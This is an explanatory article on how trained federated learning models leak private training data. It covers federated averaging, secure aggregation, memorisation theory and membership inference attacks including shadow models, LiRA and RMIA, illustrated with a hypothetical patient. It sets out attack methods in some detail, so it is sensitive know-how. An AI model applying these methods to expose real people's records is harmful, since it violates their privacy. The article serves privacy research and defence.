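# Privacy leakage from fully trained federated models

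## What federated learning protects, and what the finished model still exposes

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model across several clients, such as hospitals, banks or phones, while each client keeps its raw data. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends only the updated model to a central server, which combines these models. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. For example, a keyboard app predicts the next word better if it learns from what people type, but people also type passwords and private messages.

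Medicine has a similar problem. The United States had more than 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, but California, the state with the most, saw only a tenth of them, according to Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*. Any one hospital might treat too few patients with a rare disease to train a good model, and legal and security obstacles often prevent hospitals from pooling their records. Partly for this reason, the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for exchanging health data across borders, is testing a federated design, according to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*.

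Federated learning avoids copying records into a central database, where one break-in could expose them all. But the finished model is trained on those records and can carry traces of individual ones. Someone who has the model may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was used in training, guess a hidden fact about that person, or recover the record itself. Ellrott and colleagues recommend federated learning for suitable medical projects but warn that it is "not a privacy panacea", since it moves the risk without removing it.

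### One round of federated averaging

The standard training procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It and its variants remain among the most popular methods in practice, according to Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, an account of Google's experience. A neural network is in essence a long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them until the network makes fewer errors on its examples. One round goes as follows:

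1. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current weights, $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains a copy on its own $n_k$ records. It usually makes several passes over them, shifting the weights a little after each small batch in the direction that reduces the error.
3. The client returns its new weights, $w_{t+1}^{k}$, and keeps its records.
4. The server averages the copies, giving each client a share in proportion to its number of records:

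$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients in the round and $n$ is the total number of records they hold. Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, so their shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they return values of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50 for one weight, its new value is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.44. The server does this for every weight, sends the result out again, and repeats the process until the model stops improving. The model after the last round is the final model.

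McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images, then averaged their weights. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it made smaller errors on the full training set than either network alone. Every round of federated averaging starts from a common copy, so the average benefits from the same effect and keeps much of what the separate copies have learned.

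### Who ends up with the model

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives 2 to 100 clients as typical for federations of organisations and up to 10 billion for federations of devices. A typical phone model is trained on 100,000 to 10 million devices over 500 to 10,000 rounds. Each round uses 50 to 5,000 devices, and any one phone will probably take part only once. A hospital can take part in every round, so training may pass over its patients' records hundreds of times.

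In both cases many parties end up holding the final model. The server normally has it because it computed it, and the clients have it because they joined to get a better model. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes MELLODDY, a European project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained a shared model for drug discovery. Each company left with an identical common part, to which it attached a private part for its own prediction tasks. A phone maker may install the final model on hundreds of millions of handsets, most of whose owners contributed nothing to it.

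Some designs hide the combined model from the server. *Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) presents a system in which the server has access only to a disguised version of the model. The participating institutions then remove the disguise, so each still holds the model in plain form.

### What secure aggregation hides

The copies that clients send back can themselves reveal information about the clients' data. In the drug-discovery project, an attacker could use a single company's update to determine with more than 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in that company's data. Reconstructing records from such updates requires access during training, unlike attacks on the finished model.

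Secure aggregation is the usual defence. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) builds it on masks that cancel when the server adds up the clients' messages. For example, suppose hospitals A, B and C want to send the numbers 5, 7 and 9. A and B secretly agree on the number 4, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 10, and B and C with 3. The server receives 19 from A, 6 from B and −4 from C. None of these reveals the hospital's own number, but they add up to 21, the same total as 5, 7 and 9. In the real protocol the masks are random and cover every number in the update, so each message looks like noise. Further steps let the server recover the sum even if up to a third of the clients drop out.

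Secure aggregation does not protect the sum of the updates, which the server receives correctly. Apart from small rounding effects, the new model is the same as one computed from unmasked updates, so masking does not reduce what someone could learn from it. In an example from Bonawitz and colleagues, inspecting one user's update would reveal which words that user had recently typed. With secure aggregation, the server can tell only that at least one user in the group typed a given word. If the word is an unusual surname, even that may reveal too much.

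Specialists therefore distinguish input privacy, which covers what clients send during training, from output privacy, which covers what the trained model reveals. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), from the CDEI, a British government data ethics unit, notes that trained models are vulnerable even when the training process is completely protected. Hiding the model from the clients as well would mean training on encrypted weights. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) raises this possibility for its own secure aggregation scheme, which gives every participant the final model, but cautions that it may take a lot of computation for deep neural networks. Even then, somebody eventually has to use the model, and its outputs could still reveal information about the training data.

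### Three things an attacker can try

Suppose ten hospitals train a model that predicts how well a cancer patient will respond to chemotherapy. Each training record holds a patient's age, routine blood results, whether the patient carries a certain inherited gene variant, and how the treatment went. Maria is one of the patients.

Membership inference means deciding whether Maria's record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record, or a good part of it. An insurer, for example, might have her blood results without knowing why a doctor ordered them. It runs the results through the model and looks for signs that the model was trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines the attack as a classifier that takes a record and a model and outputs 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member.

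In attribute inference, the attacker knows some facts about Maria and wants to infer another. If the insurer knows her age, her blood results and how her treatment went, it can run the model once with the gene variant and once without it, and see which prediction is closer to her actual outcome.

In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to get the model to reproduce a training record, exactly or nearly, and needs no copy of the record to begin. This is harder with a model that outputs a single score, though CDEI shows images that researchers recovered from the weights of an object-recognition network. Models that generate text or pictures are more exposed. If the hospitals had trained a language model to draft clinical letters, an attacker might type the opening of a letter about Maria and receive the rest.

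Membership inference recovers the least information, a single bit, so researchers often use it as the basic test. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that if this attack fails, more ambitious ones would probably fail too. But the failure of a weak membership inference attack is weak evidence for that conclusion. According to Avent and colleagues, research into when one attack's failure rules out a more ambitious attack is still at an early stage.

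How much membership reveals depends on who is in the training data. Everyone in the chemotherapy model's training data has cancer, so an attacker who learns that Maria is a member learns her diagnosis. A model for detecting cancer is also trained on healthy people, so membership only changes the probability that she has cancer. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri, 2026) used data from 162 lupus patients and 99 healthy controls. An attacker who knew only that someone was among them would put the chance of lupus at 62%, far above the rate in the population but well short of a diagnosis. If the hospitals had trained on every adult in their region, membership would show little more than that Maria lives there, which may be harmless.

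### Who the attackers are

The weakest attacker is an outside user, such as a clinic that uses the model through a website. This user has black-box access, meaning they can only send queries and see the output, which may be a set of probabilities or just the predicted category. The operator can limit or log the queries.

Anyone who holds the weights has white-box access. This includes every participating hospital and anyone with full control of a phone on which the model is installed. An attacker with this access can query the model without limit or detection and can also inspect the calculations inside the network. An attacker with only black-box access, who sees just the model's answers, may be able to obtain the weights too. Avent and colleagues cite research in which attackers reconstructed a model's weights from its answers alone.

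A former client is even better placed, because it has both the weights and records similar to those of the other clients. It can use these to train reference models (also known as shadow models). Since it knows exactly which records went into each one, it can study how a model behaves differently on members and non-members. It may also have kept earlier versions of the shared model.

A former client cannot easily tell whose record it has found. In the drug-discovery project, a company could test whether some partner had used a given compound, but it could not identify the partner as long as all ten companies took part in every round. Identifying the partner becomes easier when companies join or leave partway, because a compound that can be detected in the model only after a newcomer joins probably belongs to the newcomer. In a federation of two, each party knows its own records, so any other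 training record it finds must be the partner's.

### Measuring an attack

Attacks usually give each record a score, which is higher if the record looks more like a member. The most common measure of an attack's success is the AUC, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.0.

Faes and colleagues tested secure aggregation on a method that finds patterns of gene activity shared across patients at several sites, rather than on a neural network. Their attack checks how closely the released patterns fit a given person's data, since people whose data helped shape the patterns tend to fit them better. Secure aggregation, which leaves only the merged patterns visible, cut the attack's AUC from 0.91 to 0.61. The remaining leakage comes from the merged patterns themselves, so masking the messages cannot reduce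 it.

An AUC is an average over everybody, so it can hide serious harm to a few. In a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, suppose one attack recognises 20 members with certainty and guesses blindly about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.51, barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing, yet 20 patients have lost their privacy. Suppose a second attack gives non-members scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and members scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Its AUC is 0.75, but half of the non-members also score above 0.5, so the attacker can't be sure that any particular person is a member.

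The two attacks differ in their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack identifies when its threshold is strict enough to mislabel very few non-members as members. At one false positive per 1,000 non-members, the first attack identifies about 21 of the 1,000 members and the second identifies 2.

The strict threshold matters because non-members usually far outnumber members. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, using an attack that correctly flags 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. The attack flags 100 members and 990 non-members, so only about one in eleven of the people it flags is a member. If it still flagged 10% of members but only one in 10,000 non-members, about ten in eleven would be members.

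### Differential privacy in plain words

Differential privacy is the main tool for limiting what the trained model itself reveals. The ten hospitals could train their model with or without Maria's record. Training involves chance, so either choice could produce many different models, some more likely than others. Differential privacy limits how much each model's probability can differ between the two cases. If the limit is tight, almost any model the hospitals might release would have been nearly as likely without Maria's record, so an attacker who studies it can learn little about whether her record was used. A parameter called epsilon sets the limit, and smaller values give a stronger guarantee.

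To achieve this, the training procedure caps how much any one contribution can move the model and then adds random noise. The noise reduces accuracy, and the drug companies left it out because they judged the loss unacceptable in their case. The protection also depends on the unit of privacy, which is what counts as one contribution. A guarantee for single records may be too weak for a phone user who contributes thousands of sentences, so phone systems aim to cover everything that one user supplies. Hospitals have to decide whether to cover a single record, all of one patient's records, or all of a hospital's records.

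Even with differential privacy, people can use a model's general findings about patients to infer things about Maria. If the chemotherapy model shows that a certain blood marker predicts a poor response, anyone who knows Maria has that marker can infer that she is likely to respond poorly. They could have inferred this even if she had never taken part.

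## Theory: why training retains individual records and averaging does not remove them

If the chemotherapy model predicts Maria's outcome correctly, it may have learned a pattern from other patients that also holds for her, or it may have fitted her record in particular. Only fitting her record reveals whether she took part. The hospitals could tell which happened by training the model with and without her record and comparing the results.

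### The memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this comparison into a formal definition. A training procedure $A$ runs on a dataset $S$ and produces a model $h$. Record $i$ consists of an input $x_i$ and its correct label $y_i$, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that record. The memorisation score is

$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

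The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, such as the random starting weights. Suppose the hospitals train 100 models with Maria's record and 100 without it, and 95 of the first group predict her outcome correctly but only 30 of the second. Her score is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. For a more typical patient, the two counts might be 96 and 95, giving a score of 0.01, because the model can learn the right answer from other patients' records.

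Measuring every score this way would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 records. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a method that needs only thousands. They trained each image classifier on a random 70% of the data. For each image, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. Images that scored near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Memorisation was far lower for handwritten digits, which vary much less.

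Different network designs with similar accuracy memorised largely the same images. The risk therefore seems to depend heavily on how unusual a record is within its dataset, and switching to another design may do little to protect Maria.

Feldman and Zhang also looked at where in the network memorisation happens. When they retrained the whole network each time on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, 18,099 images had memorisation scores above 0.25. When they took the inner layers from a network trained on all the images and retrained only the last layer, the number fell to 38, apparently because the inner layers had already memorised the unusual images. This suggests that keeping only the final part of a network private, as the drug companies did, would leave most of the memorisation in the shared part.

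The score depends only on whether the predicted label is right. If Maria's record raises the model's confidence in the correct answer from 70% to 99%, her score is zero, yet an attacker who sees the probabilities has a clue that her record was used in training. *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation, gives a broader version of the score that works with any measure of how well the model does on the record (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023).

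### Why accuracy can require memorisation

Feldman argued that, for some kinds of data, memorisation is necessary for the best accuracy rather than a defect that better training would remove.

Suppose the hospitals hold 10,000 records, and one patient has a combination of age, gene variant and tumour type that appears in no other record. If one in 10,000 patients in the population has this combination, a model that fits the record will tend to be right about future patients like this one, and its overall accuracy can rise by up to 0.01 percentage points. If only one in 100 million has it, the gain is practically nil. Nobody can distinguish these cases from the training data, because the combination appears once in both. If many such one-off records are useful, the small losses in accuracy from not fitting them add up. To reach the best accuracy, the model therefore has to fit all of them,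 including those that don't improve it.

The argument makes several assumptions:

- The data contain many small subgroups, and those with a frequency of roughly one in $n$, where $n$ is the number of records, together make up a substantial part of the population. The training procedure does not know in advance how common each subgroup is.
- The model cannot reliably work out the right label for a subgroup from the other subgroups.
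- Errors in the labels are rare enough that the recorded label is still the most likely one to be correct.
- Fitting one member of a subgroup changes the model's predictions for the others. Feldman calls this coupling.

In the simplest case, with no labelling errors and perfect coupling, Feldman proved that

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of one-off records the model gets wrong}$$

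$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a subgroup's share of the population, and the averages are taken over the possible subgroup sizes. The chance that a subgroup of size $\alpha$ appears exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average size of the subgroups that appear once. Labelling errors and weaker coupling reduce the penalty proportionally.

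Feldman calculated this for 50,000 records and 50,000 subgroups whose sizes follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common subgroup is a tenth as common as the first. Each one-off record that the model gets wrong adds about $0.47/n$ to the error, and about 17% of the records are one-offs. With ten classes, a model that can only guess the labels of one-off records has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error of about 15%. But if every subgroup is either well represented or extremely rare, ignoring one-off records adds almost nothing to the error.

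Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by looking for pairs in which one memorised training image noticeably improved predictions for one test image. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the paired test images from 72% to 45%, which explained nearly all of the 2.5-point drop in overall accuracy. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates, an accident of data collection, but more than 80% of the pairs were weaker and usually showed different objects that looked similar. On ImageNet the benefit of memorisation was smaller. Removing the most memorised 32% of images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

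These results support the theory for images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends it, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. Whether hospital records satisfy the theory's assumptions depends on the dataset.

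Hospitals can also accept a less accurate model in exchange for less memorisation, but some would lose more accuracy than others. In one of Feldman's calculations, capping every memorisation score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for a population with 50,000 records and by 3.5 points for a similar one with 10,000. A small hospital with distinctive patients would therefore stand to lose the most accuracy from a cap, and the model is also most likely to memorise those patients' records.

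### The gap between training and test performance

A model overfits when it does much better on its training records than on new ones. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) linked this gap to membership inference in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. They measured an attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Their simplest attack uses the model's loss, a number that measures its error on a record. If the loss can never exceed $B$, the attacker looks up the loss on the target record and answers "non-member" with probability loss$/B$. For non-members, the attacker gives this answer at a rate equal to the average test loss divided by $B$, and for members at a rate equal to the average training loss divided by $B$. The difference between the two rates is the advantage:

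$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{average test loss} - \text{average training loss}}{B}$$

For a classifier whose loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the attack labels every correctly predicted record a member. If the model is right on 99% of its training records and 80% of new ones, the advantage is 0.19. Overfitting is therefore sufficient for leakage, in the sense that any gap between the two accuracies gives an attacker an edge on average. That edge may have little practical use, because the attack wrongly flags 80% of non-members, which usually far outnumber members.

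Feldman showed that the average memorisation score also equals the expected gap in accuracy, apart from a negligible correction. In the same example the average score is 0.19, which could mean that every record has a score of 0.19, or that 19% have a score of 1 and the rest 0. Usynin and colleagues point out that because the gap is an average, it cannot be used to identify which records a model has memorised.

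For the same reason, a model can leak records without overfitting. Suppose a model has 10,000 training records, of which ten have a memorization score of 1 and the rest 0. Ten people are fully exposed, but the gap between training and test accuracy is only a tenth of a percentage point, which a developer would probably take as a sign that the model generalizes well.

Yeom and colleagues proved that a small gap between training and test performance does not guarantee privacy. They designed a malicious training procedure that teaches the model a secret answer to a meaningless-looking query for each training record. An attacker who knows the key can test for that answer, yet the model otherwise behaves normally and barely overfits. Because the procedure is designed to leak, the proof is weak evidence about ordinary training. *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*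 (2018) provides more realistic evidence. Its attack picks out unusual records and compares reference models trained with and without them. It identified training records that had a unique effect on the model, even when the model behaved much the same on training and test data.

### What averaging does to a unique record

A small invented example shows why federated averaging does not necessarily remove the influence of a record that only one client holds.

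Four clients, each with 100 records, train a linear model together. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. One feature is 1 in a single record at the first client and 0 in the other 399 records. Assume the other weights have already settled. Let $w$ be the current weight for this feature, starting at 0, and let $w^{*}$ be the value at which the model fits that single record exactly.

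The client's loss is half the squared error, averaged over its 100 records. Only one record involves $w$, so the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $(w-w^{*})/100$. With a learning rate of 1, each local step therefore closes 1% of the remaining distance to $w^{*}$, and $E$ steps close a fraction $1-0.99^{E}$. The other three clients have no reason to move this weight and send it back unchanged, so the server's average keeps a quarter of the first client's change. The next round starts from there. After $R$ rounds the weight has covered this fraction of the way:

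$$1-\left(1-\frac{1-0.99^{E}}{4}\right)^{R}$$

The table compares the result after 50 rounds with what the same number of steps would produce on all 400 records pooled, or on the first client's records alone.

| Local steps per round | Total steps | Federated averaging | Pooled data | First client alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 12% | 12% | 39% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 90% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Averaging slows the fitting of the record but does not stop it. Part of the change remains after each round, and nothing in the other clients' data pushes the weight back. With one local step per round, 1,000 rounds would also bring the weight to 92%.

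Federated averaging also protects a record hardly more than pooling the data would. McMahan and colleagues note that when every client takes one step per round on its full data, averaging those steps is the same calculation as taking one step on the pooled data. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) measured memorisation in language models and reports no clear trend between pooled and federated training.

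An attacker can learn about a record even if the model does not fit it well. In the example, only one record can move the weight away from 0, so anyone who has the final model can tell from a nonzero weight that somebody's record had the feature.

In a real neural network, many records share the same weights, so training at other clients can disturb what the network has learned about Maria, or reinforce it if their patients resemble her. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes federated averaging as carrying memory from round to round, because each client's copy is trained separately before the server averages them.

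### More clients, fewer rounds and early stopping

With 100 clients instead of four, the server keeps only a hundredth of each client's change. At 20 local steps per round, the weight in the example moves 9% of the way in 50 rounds, although it still gets 84% of the way in 1,000 rounds. Most of this protection comes from the larger dataset. Training on the same 10,000 records pooled together for 1,000 steps, as many as each client takes in 50 rounds, would move the weight about 10% of the way.

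Theory also suggests that more clients help. In *Lessons from Generalization Error Analysis of Federated Learning*, Sefidgaran, Chor and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the gap between training and test loss in federated models. For support vector machine classifiers, the limit falls with more clients and rises with more rounds. They also trained neural networks with fixed amounts of data and numbers of training steps, and the gap itself grew when the clients averaged more often. By Yeom and colleagues' result, a larger gap means a larger advantage for the simple attack. In the main setup, however, each client uses any given record in only one round, whereas hospitals usually reuse all their records in every round.

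Having only some clients take part in each round may also reduce leakage. In a ten-client example in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error and Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2020), a round leaked less when fewer clients were active.

Developers often stop training early, once accuracy on held-out records no longer improves. This can leave a unique record only partly fitted, as in the example with one local step per round. But according to Usynin and colleagues, memorisation usually begins before overfitting, so stopping at the first signs of overfitting may be too late. The long-tail argument gives one reason to expect this. If fitting one-off records improves accuracy on new patients, held-out accuracy will keep rising while the model memorises those records, and developers will have reason to continue training.

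### Forgetting

A model can also forget a record as it trains on others. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) defines a record as forgotten if, some number of steps after the model last trained on it, a given attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate.

In one experiment, researchers added a batch of images, each repeated ten times, partway through training on ImageNet and never used them again. Their membership attack stayed highly precise for many passes over the rest of the data and took ten passes to fall to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker also had a copy of the model from just before the images were added, and a federated client may well have kept such a copy.

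Forgetting was faster in a speech-recognition model. The researchers added canaries, artificial records used to measure memorisation, to the training data and removed them after 50,000 steps. After 10,000 more steps the canaries were about 330 times harder to guess, and after another 40,000 they were only slightly easier to guess than canaries never used in training.

Repeated and unusual records faded more slowly. The attack's precision dropped below 70% after about 20,000 steps for images shown ten times, but within 200 steps for images shown once.

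A model that misclassifies a training record has not necessarily forgotten it, because it may still respond to the record differently from a model that never saw it. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counted how often a network classified a training image correctly and later got it wrong, and found that this happened most to images with uncommon features. Yet Jagielski and colleagues found that traces of difficult images last longest.

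Jagielski and colleagues attribute forgetting largely to randomness in the order of the training data. An attacker who knew all the other data and the exact order could rerun training with and without the record and see which result matched the trained model. In a test on a small model, this attack was still right 97% of the time after 95 passes over the data. A hospital cannot normally run this attack on its partners because it lacks their records.

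A phone that contributes once, early in a run of several thousand rounds, should benefit most from forgetting. A hospital that takes part in every round benefits much less, because each round trains the model on the hospital's records again, and the last round comes just before release. If the hospital withdraws halfway through, the model can start to forget those records.

### Records that only seem forgotten

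A model may still hold information that an attack fails to extract. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied saved copies of two language models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, from different points in training. They prompted each model with the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of complex passages it had been trained on only once, then compared the next 64 tokens it produced with the original text.

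The model never reproduced most passages. Some of those it did reproduce disappeared from its output and returned thousands of steps later, although the model had not been trained on them again. On average, the match with the original text did not decline steadily as training went on.

The researchers suspected that the missing passages were still in the weights and that further training hid or revealed them at random. To test this, they chose passages that an earlier copy of Pythia-1B could not reproduce but a later copy could. They added a little random noise to every weight of the earlier copy, repeated this 200 times and kept the best match. This recovered many of the passages, but not passages that the model had never reproduced or had not yet seen. Generating 200 varied continuations from the unaltered model did not reliably recover the missing passages.

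This evidence comes from two models trained on pooled data, and the researchers selected passages they already knew would reappear. They also used the original text to pick the best of the 200 attempts, which an attacker looking for an unknown passage could not do. But the hidden passages had an unusually low loss in the unaltered model, so someone with a candidate text could test for it without adding noise. In a federation, every client that receives the final weights could run such a test.

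## How membership inference works against a finished model

A membership inference attack compares how the final model responds to a record with how it would have responded if it had not been trained on that record. The attacker can observe only the actual response, so the attack's strength depends largely on how well it estimates the hypothetical one.

### One threshold for everybody

The simplest attack, a version of which Yeom and colleagues analysed, compares the model's loss on a record with a fixed threshold. The insurer runs Maria's details through the model and calculates the loss from the probability it gives to her actual outcome. If the loss is below the threshold, the insurer calls her a member. The insurer needs her record, including the outcome, the model's probabilities, and some other people's records to choose a sensible threshold. The attack can work because training lowers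 the loss on training records.

But the loss is also low for anyone whose outcome is easy to predict. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The loss threshold classified about 60% of the images correctly. Of the 1% with the lowest loss, which the attack rates most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack is better at identifying non-members than members.

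### Shadow models

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to learn the signs of membership from examples. The attacker trains several shadow models, or reference models, to imitate the target, then trains a classifier to distinguish their outputs on members from their outputs on non-members. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target's output for Maria.

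The attacker needs data that resemble the target's training data and a way to train similar models. An attacker without such data can sometimes make some by altering a random record step by step and keeping the changes that make the target more confident. Shokri and colleagues attacked models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services from 10,000 shopping records. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trained the similar models only on synthetic data, the median accuracy against Google's was still 90%.

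This attack uses all of the target model's output probabilities and a separate classifier for each category the model can predict. But it applies the same rule to every record within a category, so it can still mistake a patient whose outcome is easy to predict for a member.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA (for likelihood-ratio attack), makes a separate estimate for each record. To test Maria's record, the attacker does the following:

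1. It trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with Maria's record and half without.
2. It takes the probability $p$ that each model gives to her actual outcome and converts it to a confidence score, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
3. It fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with her record and another to the scores from models trained without it.
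4. It computes the target model's score and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. The result is the likelihood ratio.

The signal is the distance between the two curves, which shows how much training on Maria's record changes the model's confidence about her. This change is memorisation in the broader sense that Usynin and colleagues describe. If the curves are accurate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other test based on the same score can identify more members at a given false-positive rate.

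Suppose Maria's scores have a mean of 3 if the model trained on her record and 1 if it did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. These means correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 73%. The hospitals' final model gives a score of 3.5, or about 97%. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda=\frac{e^{-(3.5-3)^2/2}}{e^{-(3.5-1)^2/2}}=e^{3}\approx 20$$

A score of 3.5 is therefore about 20 times as likely if the hospitals used her record as if they didn't. The AUC for this record is the chance that a random model trained with it gives a higher score than a random model trained without it. The mean scores are 2 apart, and the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})\approx 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

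A patient with a very typical illness might have scores that average 3.6 with the record in the training data and 3.4 without it. For this patient, Maria's score of 3.5 gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. A fixed loss threshold would treat the two patients identically.

Training models on each target record takes a lot of computation, though one set of reference models can serve a whole list of targets. An offline version takes less computation because it uses only models trained without the record, and measures how unusual the target's score would be among them. In Maria's case, about 0.6% of such models would score 3.5 or more.

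Carlini and colleagues compared the attacks using 256 reference models where an attack needed them:

| Attack | Accuracy on an even mix, CIFAR-10 | Members identified at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The accuracies are similar, but only LiRA identifies many members with few false positives. Setting a separate threshold for each image raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 0 to 1.7%, and rescaling the scores and fitting bell curves to them raised it to 5.6%. The rest of the gain came from also querying the model with shifted and mirrored copies of each image, which it had probably trained on too.

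The experiments also support the earlier point that overfitting is an unreliable guide to leakage. Some models with the same gap between training and test accuracy differed a hundredfold in how many members LiRA could identify.

### Why the prior matters

A likelihood ratio of 20 does not mean that Maria is a member with 95% probability. That depends on the prior, the probability that the attacker would have given before looking at the model:

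$$\text{odds after the attack} = \text{odds before the attack}\times\Lambda$$

With an even prior, the odds rise from 1:1 to 20:1, so the chance that Maria is a member is about 95%. With a prior of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17%. To reach 95% with that lower prior, the attacker would need a likelihood ratio of about 1,900, which for Maria means a score of about 5.8. Only about three in 1,000 models trained with her record would score that high.

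The prior therefore affects who is at risk. An insurer that screens all its customers starts with a low prior for each, so most of the people it flags on evidence like this would be non-members. If it already knows that Maria had chemotherapy at one of the ten hospitals in the right years, its prior for her is high and it can become nearly certain that she is a member, but this adds little because it already knows she had cancer. The danger is greater when an attacker has narrowed down the candidates without knowing the sensitive fact, for example if an employer knows that Maria spent several weeks at one of the hospitals but not why.

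A weak inference can also do harm. An insurer might raise Maria's premium because her chance of being a member has risen from 1% to 17%, even though she is probably not a member.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested how far an attacker could trust LiRA's positive results in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They set the threshold using the reference models, aiming for one false positive per 100,000 non-members. Earlier tests had often used the target model's own training data, which an outside attacker would not have. For a CIFAR-10 model trained with standard measures against overfitting, the share of flagged images that were members averaged 91% when the prior probability of membership was 10%, and 67% when it was 1%. When training started from a model already trained on other images, the share was 71% with a 10% prior.

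The attack also found fewer members in these models. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it identified 10.3% of members in the original set-up, 2.7% with measures against overfitting, and 0.5% with both those measures and a pre-trained model. Retraining changed which images the attack flagged at the strictest thresholds. A single positive result is therefore weaker evidence about a person than LiRA's best published figures suggest, although the researchers caution that an attacker could still use one to choose whom to investigate further.

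### Attacks with one or two reference models

LiRA works best with dozens or hundreds of reference models, which few attackers can train if each is large. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces an attack called RMIA that can work with one or two. It compensates for having fewer models by comparing Maria with many other people from the same population.

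Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the target model gives to the right answer for record $x$, and $\bar p(x)$ the average probability that the reference models give. The attack computes $p(x)/\bar p(x)$ for Maria and the same ratio for each comparison record $z$. Its score is the share of comparison records for which

$$\frac{p(x)/\bar p(x)}{p(z)/\bar p(z)}\ge\gamma$$

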